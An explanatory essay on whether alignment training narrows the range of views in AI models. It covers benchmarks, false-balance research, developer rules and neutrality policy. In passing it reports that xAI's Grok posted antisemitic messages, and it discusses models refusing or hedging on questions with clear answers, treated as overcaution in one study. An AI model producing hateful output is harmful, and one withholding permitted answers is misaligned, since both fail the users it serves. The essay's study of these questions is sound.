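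This is good evidence that less variety between samples does not necessarily mean fewer views for the user. It is weaker evidence about how many views survive, because "both" means only that a response presents the two sides of a yes-or-no question. A response on compulsory voting could be coded "both" for one sentence about turnout and one about liberty, while omitting civic duty, uninformed votes and the cost of enforcement. It could also omit intermediate positions, such as making people register but not vote. If five base-model samples had mentioned all of these between them, readers of the single response would miss most of the debate, but the stance codes would still show an improvement.

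The second experiment addresses content more directly, but it relies on GPT-4, itself an aligned model, to decide what is helpful. If alignment training teaches models to disfavor blunt or unpopular opinions, GPT-4 may rate a base-model response as unhelpful for the same reason that the chat model avoids it. Lake and colleagues read a small sample of GPT-4's quality ratings and generally agreed with how it ranked the responses. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't test for this bias. People from each side of the controversies would be better judges of whether something useful was missing.

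The questions also vary in how contested they are. One is about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and changing the answer from "no" to "both" would make it worse by creating false balance. Counting two-sided responses therefore rewards a model for presenting disagreement even where the evidence is conclusive.

Finally, the comparison covers only views that appeared in the base model's responses. If the web contains little text by members of a community, or mostly text about them by outsiders, the community's position may be missing from both versions of the model. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against assuming that aligned models will handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings.

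The two sets of results are compatible, because a model that usually presents both sides in prose can still put nearly all its probability on one answer to a multiple-choice survey question. The survey results are evidence against using aligned models to simulate a population, while the free-text results are more relevant to what users read. Both studies used small models several generations old, so neither measures how strong either effect is in current assistants.

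### More recent models

These comparisons are hard to repeat on current assistants because they require both the base model and the aligned one, and companies generally do not release the base models behind their leading products. Recent studies mostly compare aligned models with people or with one another, so they can show whether the range of views is narrow but not whether alignment training narrowed it.

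The largest such comparison concerns values rather than explicit political positions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as for help with writing or travel plans. For most requests, the researchers prepared a balanced response and two responses at opposite ends of one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Participants chose their favourite from these three responses and a standard one from Llama 3.3 70B.

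People varied widely within every country. Their average scores clustered around the balanced responses, but a substantial proportion fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Then 21 models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

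These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that aligned models gather every view into one response, because a response that gave the religious and secular perspectives equal weight should have scored near the middle. The scoring may exaggerate the secular lean, since a response could count as fully secular even if it were only somewhat more secular than the balanced one. The requests also differ from contested questions. Someone who asks for travel tips has not asked for an account of several value systems, and a model might present both sides on abortion yet be consistently secular when it comforts a grieving user.

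Zhang and colleagues also show that models can still express the missing values. They first sampled sets of four responses from each model in the ordinary way. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. When they instead told the model to write four responses that represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Raising the temperature did not have a consistent effect, since more randomness in word choice need not produce more variety in values.

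This also matters for the next round of training, because raters can choose only among the responses they see. If two candidate replies to a bereaved user are both secular, a religious rater cannot show by choosing between them that she wants one that mentions faith. In experiments with several common alignment methods, Zhang and colleagues could not teach models traditional or survival values well from ordinary sets of candidates, even when the candidates came from 21 models. All the methods worked considerably better when a single model wrote deliberately varied candidates. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. Without such variety, a lean in one generation of models can persist into the next, much as an answer missing from the starting model stays missing in the analysis of preference collapse.

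*Artificial Hivemind* converted models' responses to 100 open-ended requests from real users into numerical representations and scored how similar they were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between 50 responses from one model to one request was above 0.8. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answer the same request with different ideas also exceed 0.8. An essay for compulsory voting and one against it might well also score above 0.8, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Responses in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as these pairs of different ideas, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither team compared the models with people who had answered the same requests.

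It is unclear how much of this applies to opinions. The 100 requests came from a larger dataset that is 58% creative writing, and two similar slogans for a phone case provide no evidence about the range of political views. *Artificial Hivemind* also does not identify the cause, but lists pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination from other models' output as possibilities.

In the same paper, the researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of many responses and pairs of responses, 31,250 in total. The scores of reward models and of language models used as judges correlated less strongly with the average human rating where the raters disagreed most. If the same is true of opinions, the reward used in alignment training is least reliable on the questions that divide people most. Some of the drop in correlation may be a statistical effect, because responses that divide raters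 often have middling averages, and correlations tend to be weaker when the averages differ little.

The best recent clue about contested questions specifically comes from the approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected. The default answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored closer to the balanced answer than to the one-sided ones, which suggests that current assistants often give two-sided answers on familiar American controversies. The ratings do not show how many positions those answers contained, or what the corresponding base models would have written.

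### What would count as collapse

A view has disappeared from a model only if no reasonable prompt can bring it back. None of these experiments shows that this has happened to a widely held opinion, and the success of Zhang and colleagues' instruction is evidence that it hasn't happened to the values they studied. But few users will think to ask for a perspective they have never met, so the model's default response matters more.

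A single response would be convincing evidence of collapse if it omitted reasonable positions that a reader would have found in a handful of base-model samples. To test for this, researchers would have to count positions and arguments instead of stances, take the list from people who hold the views, and have such people judge what is missing. If the aligned model's response covered four of the five positions in the base model's samples and left out only an incoherent one, the model's lack of variety across samples would not harm a user who wants the range of views. Lake and colleagues found something close to this in small models, subject to the doubts about their judge.

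If a model's samples agree on one side of a question that divides people, everyone would count that as a loss. A shift from 60% no to 98.9% no is a clear case. If 99.98% of samples present both sides instead, only someone who wants the model to reproduce public opinion would count the change as a loss. Researchers should therefore report which stance the samples converge on as well as how much they vary. To measure how far a model has moved from public opinion, they would need to code the stances in its free-text answers and compare them with a survey, because multiple-choice probabilities can differ from what a model writes.

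Across all assistants, collapse would mean that products from different companies lean the same way or omit the same positions. The closest example is the 21 models that shared one region of the value scales, at least for everyday requests in English. To attribute this to alignment training, researchers would have to show that the base models of the same families were more spread out. Views can also be lost at this level when answers are two-sided. If every assistant presents the same case for and against compulsory voting, a user who compares three of them may still never read about automatic registration.

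## Which questions are open, and which views count as reasonable

Anyone who wants to count the reasonable positions an assistant has left out must first decide whether the question is open, and then which positions are reasonable. Suppose a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found that it doesn't, and a good assistant would say so. A range answer would give the refuted claim its own paragraph, and an assistant that matched the distribution of opinion would tell some parents that the vaccine is dangerous because part of the public believes it.

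Developers who prefer single answers also need to decide which questions are open, because the assistant has to know whether to present the best-supported answer as an established fact or as a judgement that many informed people reject. The majority's answer to a factual question can be false. There is also no sensible midpoint between "the vaccine causes autism" and "it doesn't", though a compromise may be a good way to settle a speed limit.

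Most topics contain both open and settled claims, so developers have to decide which claims are open, rather than which topics. It is settled that human activity is warming the climate, but how heavily to tax carbon is still open. Compulsory voting combines a factual question about turnout with a value question about the freedom to abstain. An assistant that classified the whole topic as open or settled would end up presenting either the effect on turnout as a matter of opinion or a value judgement as a research finding.

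### When evidence and popularity disagree

Sorensen and colleagues accept an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. On compulsory voting, both criteria allow the same two answers, but on other questions they allow different ones.

In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of American adults said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. The evidence that humans descended from earlier species is conclusive, so human evolution is a correct answer by the paper's definition. But 37% is surely a significant swath of the population, so separate creation appears to qualify as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the window for questions with no single established correct answer, which suggests that developers should look for a correct answer first and use the window only if they don't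 find one. On that reading, the assistant simply explains evolution.

This works less well when popular opinion is more lopsided, because the definition also counts an answer as correct if people of various backgrounds overwhelmingly agree on it. If nearly everyone in every country believed a false rumour about a food additive, both the rumour and its refutation would count as correct. Requiring agreement across backgrounds gives some protection, particularly against a majority that shares an interest in the answer, but it doesn't help with mistakes that people of all backgrounds make.

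A well-argued view with few supporters raises the opposite problem. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, since it harmed nobody. The view was so unpopular that he never published it. If good arguments count as suggestive evidence, Bentham's view meets the definition even without popular support. The method that Sorensen and colleagues suggest for finding the window would probably exclude it. Developers would survey a population, group similar responses together and remove groups that fall below a minimum level of support, and a survey of England in 1785 is unlikely to have found Bentham's position.

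They also suggest asking people which answers are reasonable, rather than which answer they hold. Perhaps only 5% of the public would choose representatives by lot, but most of the rest would regard the idea as eccentric but defensible. A poll about reasonableness would therefore count it as reasonable. The same poll would have excluded Bentham's position, which most of his contemporaries thought was monstrous. Expert judges might have done better, but Sorensen and colleagues note that relying on them is difficult to scale.

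Deciding which views count as reasonable affects test scores as well as answers. Suppose one answer about human origins presents evolution and separate creation side by side, and another explains only evolution. If the window of reasonable views contains only evolution, the second answer covers all of it, while half the positions in the first fall outside it. If the window contains both views, the first answer is perfect and the second covers half the window. Two evaluators could therefore agree about everything an assistant wrote and still rank the two answers in opposite orders.

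Even someone who goes only by evidence has to decide how much is enough. Let c be the probability that the leading answer is correct, F the harm done by presenting a correct answer as just one view among several, and S the harm done by presenting a wrong answer as settled. Treating the answer as settled does less expected harm if

(1 − c)S < cF, or equivalently c > S/(S + F)

If wrongly treating a question as settled is as harmful as wrongly treating it as open, the answer only has to be more likely than not for the question to count as settled. If the first mistake is nineteen times as bad, the answer's probability has to exceed 95%. So two developers who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether a question is open, because they weigh the harms differently. Questions are sometimes treated as settled too soon. In early 2020, American health officials advised the public against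 wearing masks, and by April they were recommending them. An assistant that had stated the original advice as settled fact would have made the change harder for users to understand.

This calculation requires estimating c, which is hard when the dispute is about values. For those disputes, developers need another account of what makes a disagreement reasonable.

### Criteria from classrooms and political philosophy

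Teachers face much the same choice when they decide whether to steer pupils towards an answer. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, the philosopher of education Michael Hand (2008) defends what he calls the epistemic criterion, which he takes from the earlier philosopher Robert Dearden. Under this criterion, a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it that are not contrary to reason. Hand argues that teachers should explain the different views on such questions impartially, but should aim to convince pupils of the answer where reason settles the matter.

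Hand contrasts this criterion with two rivals. Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if many people actually disagree about it. Dearden objected that people could then make any settled matter controversial just by denying it. Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democratic state, such as liberty and equality, don't entail an answer.

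Hand argues mainly from the purpose of education, which he takes to be equipping pupils to think and act rationally. A teacher who presents a refuted claim as still open, or an unresolved question as settled, gives pupils a false idea of how strong the reasons are. He objects to the political criterion because public values show what a state may require of citizens, but there can be good reasons to accept a moral claim that no state should enforce.

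The criteria give different results for the examples so far. In an earlier article, Hand argued that teachers should present homosexuality as morally acceptable, because the arguments against it fail.

| Question | Behavioural criterion | Epistemic criterion | Political criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did humans descend from earlier species? | Open | Settled | Does not apply |
| Should voting be compulsory? | Open | Open | Open |
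| Is sex between men morally wrong? | Open | Settled, on Hand's view | Open as a private moral question |
| Should we choose representatives by lot? | Depends on whether 5% is enough | Open | Open |

The epistemic criterion is the best of these for factual questions, because a user who asks about vaccines wants to know about vaccines, not public opinion. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge the arguments. People who think homosexuality is wrong generally believe the arguments support them, and Hand's verdict will not persuade them that the procedure was fair. The behavioural criterion avoids this problem because anyone can check a poll.

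Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy (2015) describe another observable test in *The Political Classroom*. They call an issue politically authentic if it has traction in public life, for instance by appearing on ballots, in court cases or in party platforms. This test would filter out idle contrarianism, and a company could apply it without judging the merits. But a party could make a settled scientific question count as open by adding it to its platform.

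Adults who consult an assistant also differ from pupils in that they can stop using it, and nobody has made the company responsible for educating them. These differences seem to be a reason to leave more moral questions open than Hand would in a classroom. They are a weaker reason to leave factual questions open, since an adult who asks whether a treatment works may be about to take it.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls explains why disagreement persists in free societies even among people who reason well. He calls the causes the burdens of judgement. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, or apply vague concepts differently to hard cases. Their different experiences of life also shape how they judge.

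This describes the dispute over compulsory voting well. A developer who followed Rawls would ask whether the burdens of judgement explain a disagreement or whether one side is ignoring available evidence, and would treat the number of people on each side only as a clue to the answer.

Rawls mostly uses "reasonable" to describe people and their overall moral or religious outlooks, not answers to single questions. For him, reasonable people are willing to cooperate on fair terms. They also accept that the burdens of judgement, which are the reasons careful people still disagree, limit what they can demand of one another. Someone can meet this standard and believe that God created humans 10,000 years ago. Their outlook deserves respect in politics even though their claim about the date is false. Treating an answer as reasonable because many people hold it confuses respect for their outlook with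 support for the answer.

Fisher and colleagues use Rawls's phrase "reasonable pluralism" for answers that present all reasonable views, and they point out that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Rawls was also writing about the use of state power. He thought that citizens deciding fundamental political questions should rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". This leaves it unclear whether the conclusions must be uncontroversial among scientists or among the public. If they must be uncontroversial among the public, a determined minority could exclude climate science from political argument by disputing it.

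A workable combination would be to apply the epistemic criterion to factual claims and to treat a value question as open if fully informed people would still weigh the considerations differently. Some value questions would still be settled. Few people today think that slavery is permissible, and those who do generally refuse to give its victims' interests any weight, which is hard to attribute to the burdens of judgement. Other cases, such as abortion, would be hard to classify because the sides disagree about whose interests count.

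### What false balance does to readers

Research on news coverage suggests that readers often can't easily recognise a weak position, so including too many could do harm. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, although scientific opinion was far less divided.

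Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested the effect of such coverage in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013). They assigned 327 people to read one of four texts: an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only the claims for a link, one with only the claims against it, or something unrelated. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. They appeared to be less certain because they thought the experts were divided.

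An answer that gives the range of views can be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with a false idea of expert opinion.

Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) casts some doubt on Sorensen and colleagues' suggested remedy of stating the support for each view. Koehler told all participants how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements, and some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less of a difference between the issues on which economists nearly all agreed and the issues that divided them, so the vivid comments apparently weakened the effect of the counts.

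Other researchers have had more success with explicit explanations. In *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation*, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) found in an experiment with 714 people that giving contrarians equal voice with climate scientists lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement, especially among strong supporters of free markets. Warning people beforehand, either by explaining the misleading technique or by emphasising the consensus, largely prevented this. In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) found that readers doubted the consensus on climate change more when both sides were presented as equals, and that a statement about the weight of the evidence reduced that doubt.

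These findings are compatible if readers need to be told what the numbers mean. An assistant that has to mention the supposed link between vaccines and autism should therefore begin with what the evidence shows, and then explain why some people believe otherwise. Placing a percentage beside each of two equally long paragraphs might not be enough. The experiments used news-style texts and expert panels, so the size of the effect in a conversation is uncertain. Unlike a newspaper reader, a user can ask the assistant which side is right, but someone who already thinks experts are divided may see no reason to ask.

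Most of these experiments concern questions with a strong expert consensus, so they don't show that two-sided answers mislead people about compulsory voting. Readers who conclude that people are divided on compulsory voting are right. The evidence supports deciding correctly whether a question is open before choosing the format of the answer.

### The rules developers publish

AI companies now write some of these rulings down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI told its assistant to give views attention in proportion to their prominence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, objected that this seemed to let popular opinion decide what deserves attention and even what is true, and proposed treating facts and values separately. One of OpenAI's own examples illustrates the worry.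 When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, OpenAI recommended replying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant was not there to persuade anyone.

OpenAI substantially revised its Model Spec in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes objectivity as the default and says answers to politically sensitive questions should not promote an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists an objective point of view among the "user-level" principles, which a user can override by explicit instruction, so someone can still ask for an essay that argues only for compulsory voting. The 2025 rules called for a fair description of significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support. They also made an exception for clear violations of fundamental human rights, so an assistant asked whether slavery is acceptable should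 not survey opinion.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because a question's wording can hide the need to decide whether its premise is true. For example, "Why did doctors cover up the link between vaccines and autism?" assumes there is a link, and an assistant that simply listed possible motives would have accepted that assumption.

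OpenAI reorganised the whole document on October 29, 2026, around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own choices. It removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as a firmer standard, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks they would like to hear.

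*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who mentioned in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer explains that supporters see the decision as a check on agency power, while critics expect weaker expert regulation and more litigation. The bad answer adopts the critics' view without telling the user why.

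That example shows when to ignore a user's politics, but not how to tell whether a question is open. Both views of the court decision have many supporters and respectable arguments, so every criterion counts the question as open. thezvi complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A harder example would have the same user ask whether a policy popular with Democrats had worked, when most studies found that it had failed.

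Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies less on rules. Anthropic explains that rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but often fail to anticipate every situation, so it generally prefers to cultivate good judgement. It wants Claude, like a civil servant or mediator, to offer balanced information on contested subjects and to avoid volunteering opinions on heated political issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the Earth, Claude should state the answer plainly even if some people dislike it.

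Anthropic's approach is close to combining Hand's epistemic criterion with Rawls's explanation of disagreement. Popularity alone does not make a question open, and Anthropic explicitly rules out false balance. It also wants Claude to be able to make the best case for a position in terms its supporters would recognise, which resembles the test behind maximum equal approval. The drawback is that the approach relies on judgement, which Anthropic acknowledges is generally harder for outsiders to predict and evaluate. For example, someone who thinks Claude wrongly treated a question as settled has no list of settled questions to consult.

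Other companies have published less detailed standards. In its overview of the Gemini app, Google proposes that Gemini give multiple perspectives on subjective topics that primary or authoritative sources cannot settle, unless the user requests a specific point of view. This makes balance depend on the evidence, but Google decides which sources are authoritative. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue, but it did not explain how to decide which issues are contentious.

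xAI published the standing instructions for its assistant Grok in 2025. They told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. For a time they also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed that line in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. An evidence requirement in the instructions evidently did not ensure that the model applied it.

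Written rules show what a company intends, not what its models do. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found gaps between several developers' rules and their models' behaviour.

### Who makes the rulings

The companies would rather not decide moral questions for everyone. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but it adjudicates morality whenever it tells a model that slavery is wrong and that abortion is a matter for balanced discussion. Most people would accept both judgments. Questions that fall between these two are harder. On whether it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, for example, a company has to choose between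 treating a widespread practice as acceptable, condemning it and presenting a debate.

Commercial interests may also influence which questions a company treats as open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. For a company with customers on both sides of a question, presenting both views is usually safer, even when the evidence has settled the question. This doesn't show that OpenAI has misclassified any question, but it is a reason to want someone outside the company to check its classifications.

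For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their views with its rules. It found that people largely agreed with the rules, and it changed some of them where people disagreed. Public input on general rules is easier to justify than public input on facts, because a rule such as "describe significant views fairly" is about how people want to be treated. Letting respondents vote on whether a particular scientific finding is settled would bring back the behavioural criterion.

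A survey of a thousand people can't represent every affected group well. Suppose ten of the respondents, or 1%, belong to a religious minority. If eight of them object to a rule that the other 990 respondents accept, approval is still above 99%. A developer who looked only at the total would miss the objection, so a fair process would have to report results by group, as Stray's approval test does.

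### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows United States federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

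On factual questions, the order comes close to Hand's criterion, because it ties uncertainty to the state of the information and not to how many people disagree. The neutrality principle is harder to apply evenly, because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Researchers use experiments to study whether employers treat otherwise identical applicants differently by race, while how governments should respond is a question of value. The order places the whole subject under ideology, which partly decides in advance what a neutral answer may contain. A government with different politics could use the same structure and name a different dogma.

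The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued guidance in December 2025 titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models, and had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must also obtain basic documentation from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy and a model description, and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance sets no numerical limit on slant.

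The order lets agencies charge a supplier for the cost of removing a model if they end the contract over a violation, which could be a substantial penalty. But it also lets suppliers meet the neutrality principle partly by publishing their instructions to the model, specifications or evaluations, so a company can comply by disclosing a judgement as well as by removing it.

The requirements apply to what agencies buy, not to what companies offer the public. Fisher and colleagues explain that wider rules would face difficulties because the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', and recent Supreme Court decisions treat a platform's content moderation choices as protected expression. They warn that government restrictions on these choices may be unconstitutional. A condition on purchases avoids much of this problem, although companies that don't want to maintain a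 separate government model may apply the same rules to the models they offer the public.

### Whether an assistant can be neutral

Rules that demand neutrality assume that a model can achieve it or come close. Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible. They give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

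One argument is that no point on the political spectrum is neutral. A moderate view between left and right is itself a political position, and the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility that some people reject. This argument is convincing against compromise answers that claim to be neutral. For example, automatic voter registration with voluntary turnout is a third policy, and someone who wants compulsory voting has no reason to see it as impartial. An answer that gives the range of views is less vulnerable to this argument because it describes positions without adopting the middle one. Even so, the writer has to decide which positions to include and in what order, and cannot justify those decisions without relying on some values.

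Fisher and colleagues also argue that taking no position favours the stronger side, as when a neutral country's inaction benefits the more powerful party in a war. The analogy fits some refusals, such as when an assistant won't explain tenants' legal rights and landlords with lawyers benefit. It fits less well when an assistant explains both sides of a dispute but doesn't choose between them, because users then read the weaker side's case, which they might not otherwise have seen.

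Their argument about measurement is weaker still. Whether neutrality means neutral consequences or neutral intentions, it would be difficult to verify, because nobody can predict all the consequences of an answer or be certain of a developer's intentions. But that doesn't make neutrality impossible, and researchers can also measure other things, such as whether each side considers an answer fair.

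The technical obstacles to neutrality concern today's systems. Training data and human raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give one-sided responses, as an assistant that matches the distribution of opinion in a population does by design. These problems don't show that neutrality is impossible in principle, because better methods might reduce them.

The arguments support only the conclusion that no answer can be neutral between every set of values, including those that reject tolerance. Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already value tolerance. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways of approximating it. The first four concern a single response, the next three concern one system's general behaviour, and the last concerns all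 available assistants.

| Approximation | What it could look like for compulsory voting | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss it | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | It describes how elections work but doesn't answer | Frustrates users, and facts about current practice can seem to endorse it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views | Long answers and possible false balance |
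| Output transparency | It argues for one side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant can still influence readers |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats users alike, whatever their party or location | Leaves no room for personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It takes the side that the user already favours | Reinforces existing opinions |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's known leanings | The leanings remain |
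| Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants lean different ways | Contradictory answers and uneven quality |

Fisher and colleagues rate each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control, and none satisfies all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. But a heavily slanted assistant could still meet its standard. An assistant that told every user to oppose compulsory voting would treat them all alike, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that uniform answers can be biased. Uniform neutrality is best understood as a check on unequal treatment that developers can use alongside another method.

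Some of these methods also conflict with each other. Under reflective neutrality, an assistant would give the committed Democrat a critical account of the Supreme Court decision and a Republican a favourable one. OpenAI's October rules forbid this unless the user asks for it. OpenAI has the better case, because a user who doesn't know that an answer has been tailored can't correct for it. If the user requests a one-sided argument, the tailoring is at least visible. The federal order similarly permits ideological judgements that users ask for or can readily see.

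Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree, which developers could fix in advance, for choosing among the methods for a single response. They concede that it would struggle with questions such as "Is climate change caused by human activity?", where people may interpret the tree's questions differently, so the tree may not settle whether such a question is open. They also describe learning from users' preferences instead, which adapts better to unusual cases but risks favouring the majority.

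The researchers tested their scheme on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old. They first chose the treatment they considered desirable for each type of question, and acknowledged that these choices were subjective. They then used GPT-4o to label the models' responses. Two people checked a small sample, and agreement was 75%, so modest differences between models mean little.

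Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions and decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so for 64.6% of them, while Claude presented several views for 68.8%. By that standard, Claude was too cautious. But the Declaration covers paid holidays as well as slavery. Presenting several views on slavery would be false balance, while people who accept the same facts about work and prosperity do disagree about whether paid holidays are a universal right. Treating every article as settled makes some defensible answers that present several views look like errors.

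They considered a balanced discussion of a conspiracy theory appropriate when the question showed real curiosity, for instance by asking for the arguments for and against the theory. They preferred a refusal when the question was manipulative or assumed that the theory was true. The wording of a question affects which reply is helpful, but it doesn't change the evidence. A curious user should learn that a theory is baseless if it is, and a user who assumes it is true would often gain more from a correction than from a refusal.

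Fisher and colleagues also propose a political nutrition label for AI systems. It would show a system's economic and social leanings separately and describe possible sources of bias, such as the training data and the people who rated responses. Different countries and languages would need their own labels. A developer could add a list of disputed claims that its assistant treats as settled, with the evidence for each, so that users who disagreed could challenge specific claims. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what the label contains.

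## How much of the range current assistants present

Once developers decide a question is open, they can check how many of the reasonable views an assistant's answer includes. Lake and colleagues recorded only whether an answer presented both sides, but newer tests collect the views from people who hold them. Journalists and academics have also audited the models behind popular assistants. The results conflict so much that the same company's models can look the most balanced in one test and the most one-sided in another.

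### Asking the people who hold each view

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) created OvertonBench, which measures coverage by asking people whether a model's answer represents them. They recruited a sample of 1,208 people in the United States that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions they chose, 15 were political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concerned values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

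Each participant received three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view and rated answers from eight models. The rating question was "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

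Poole-Dayan and colleagues identify distinct views from people's votes on statements, so no language model has to decide which opinions resemble each other. Their algorithm, adapted from the online consultation tool Polis, groups people who agree and disagree with the same statements, and it chooses the number of groups separately for each question. On compulsory voting, for example, people who endorse statements about civic duty and reject statements about the freedom to abstain form one group, however differently they word their own views.

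A view counts as covered if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". Coverage is the share of views that pass:

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) × Σ 1[y ∈ M(x)]

Here |W(x)| is the number of views in the window, and the sum counts how many of them model M's answer to question x covers. A model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions.

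Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether the government should make gun control stricter or protect broad rights to own guns. They found six views. An answer that satisfies the people who want stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and those who want some regulation but also affirm gun rights (about 5%) covers two of the six views, so its coverage is 0.33. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it raises the score to 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores, and the other seven models covered none of the six views.

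The eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The table compares their average with some reference points.

| Answers | Every view counts equally | Views weighted by support |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that covers one view per question | 0.169 | not reported |
| An answer that covers only the largest view | not reported | 0.524 |
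| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The average model therefore covers more than one view but well under half of them. The pooled row counts a view as covered if any of the eight answers covers it, so a user who read all eight would still miss nearly a third. The models' scores ranged only from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, and only Gemma's differed reliably from the average.

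Surprisingly, an answer that satisfied only the largest group would beat seven of the eight models on the weighted score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups vary more, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The rating question may also work against balanced answers. A supporter of stricter gun laws who reads one paragraph for her side and one against it might reasonably choose 3, because half the answer represents somebody else's view. If everyone did this, an answer that presented every view fairly would have zero coverage.

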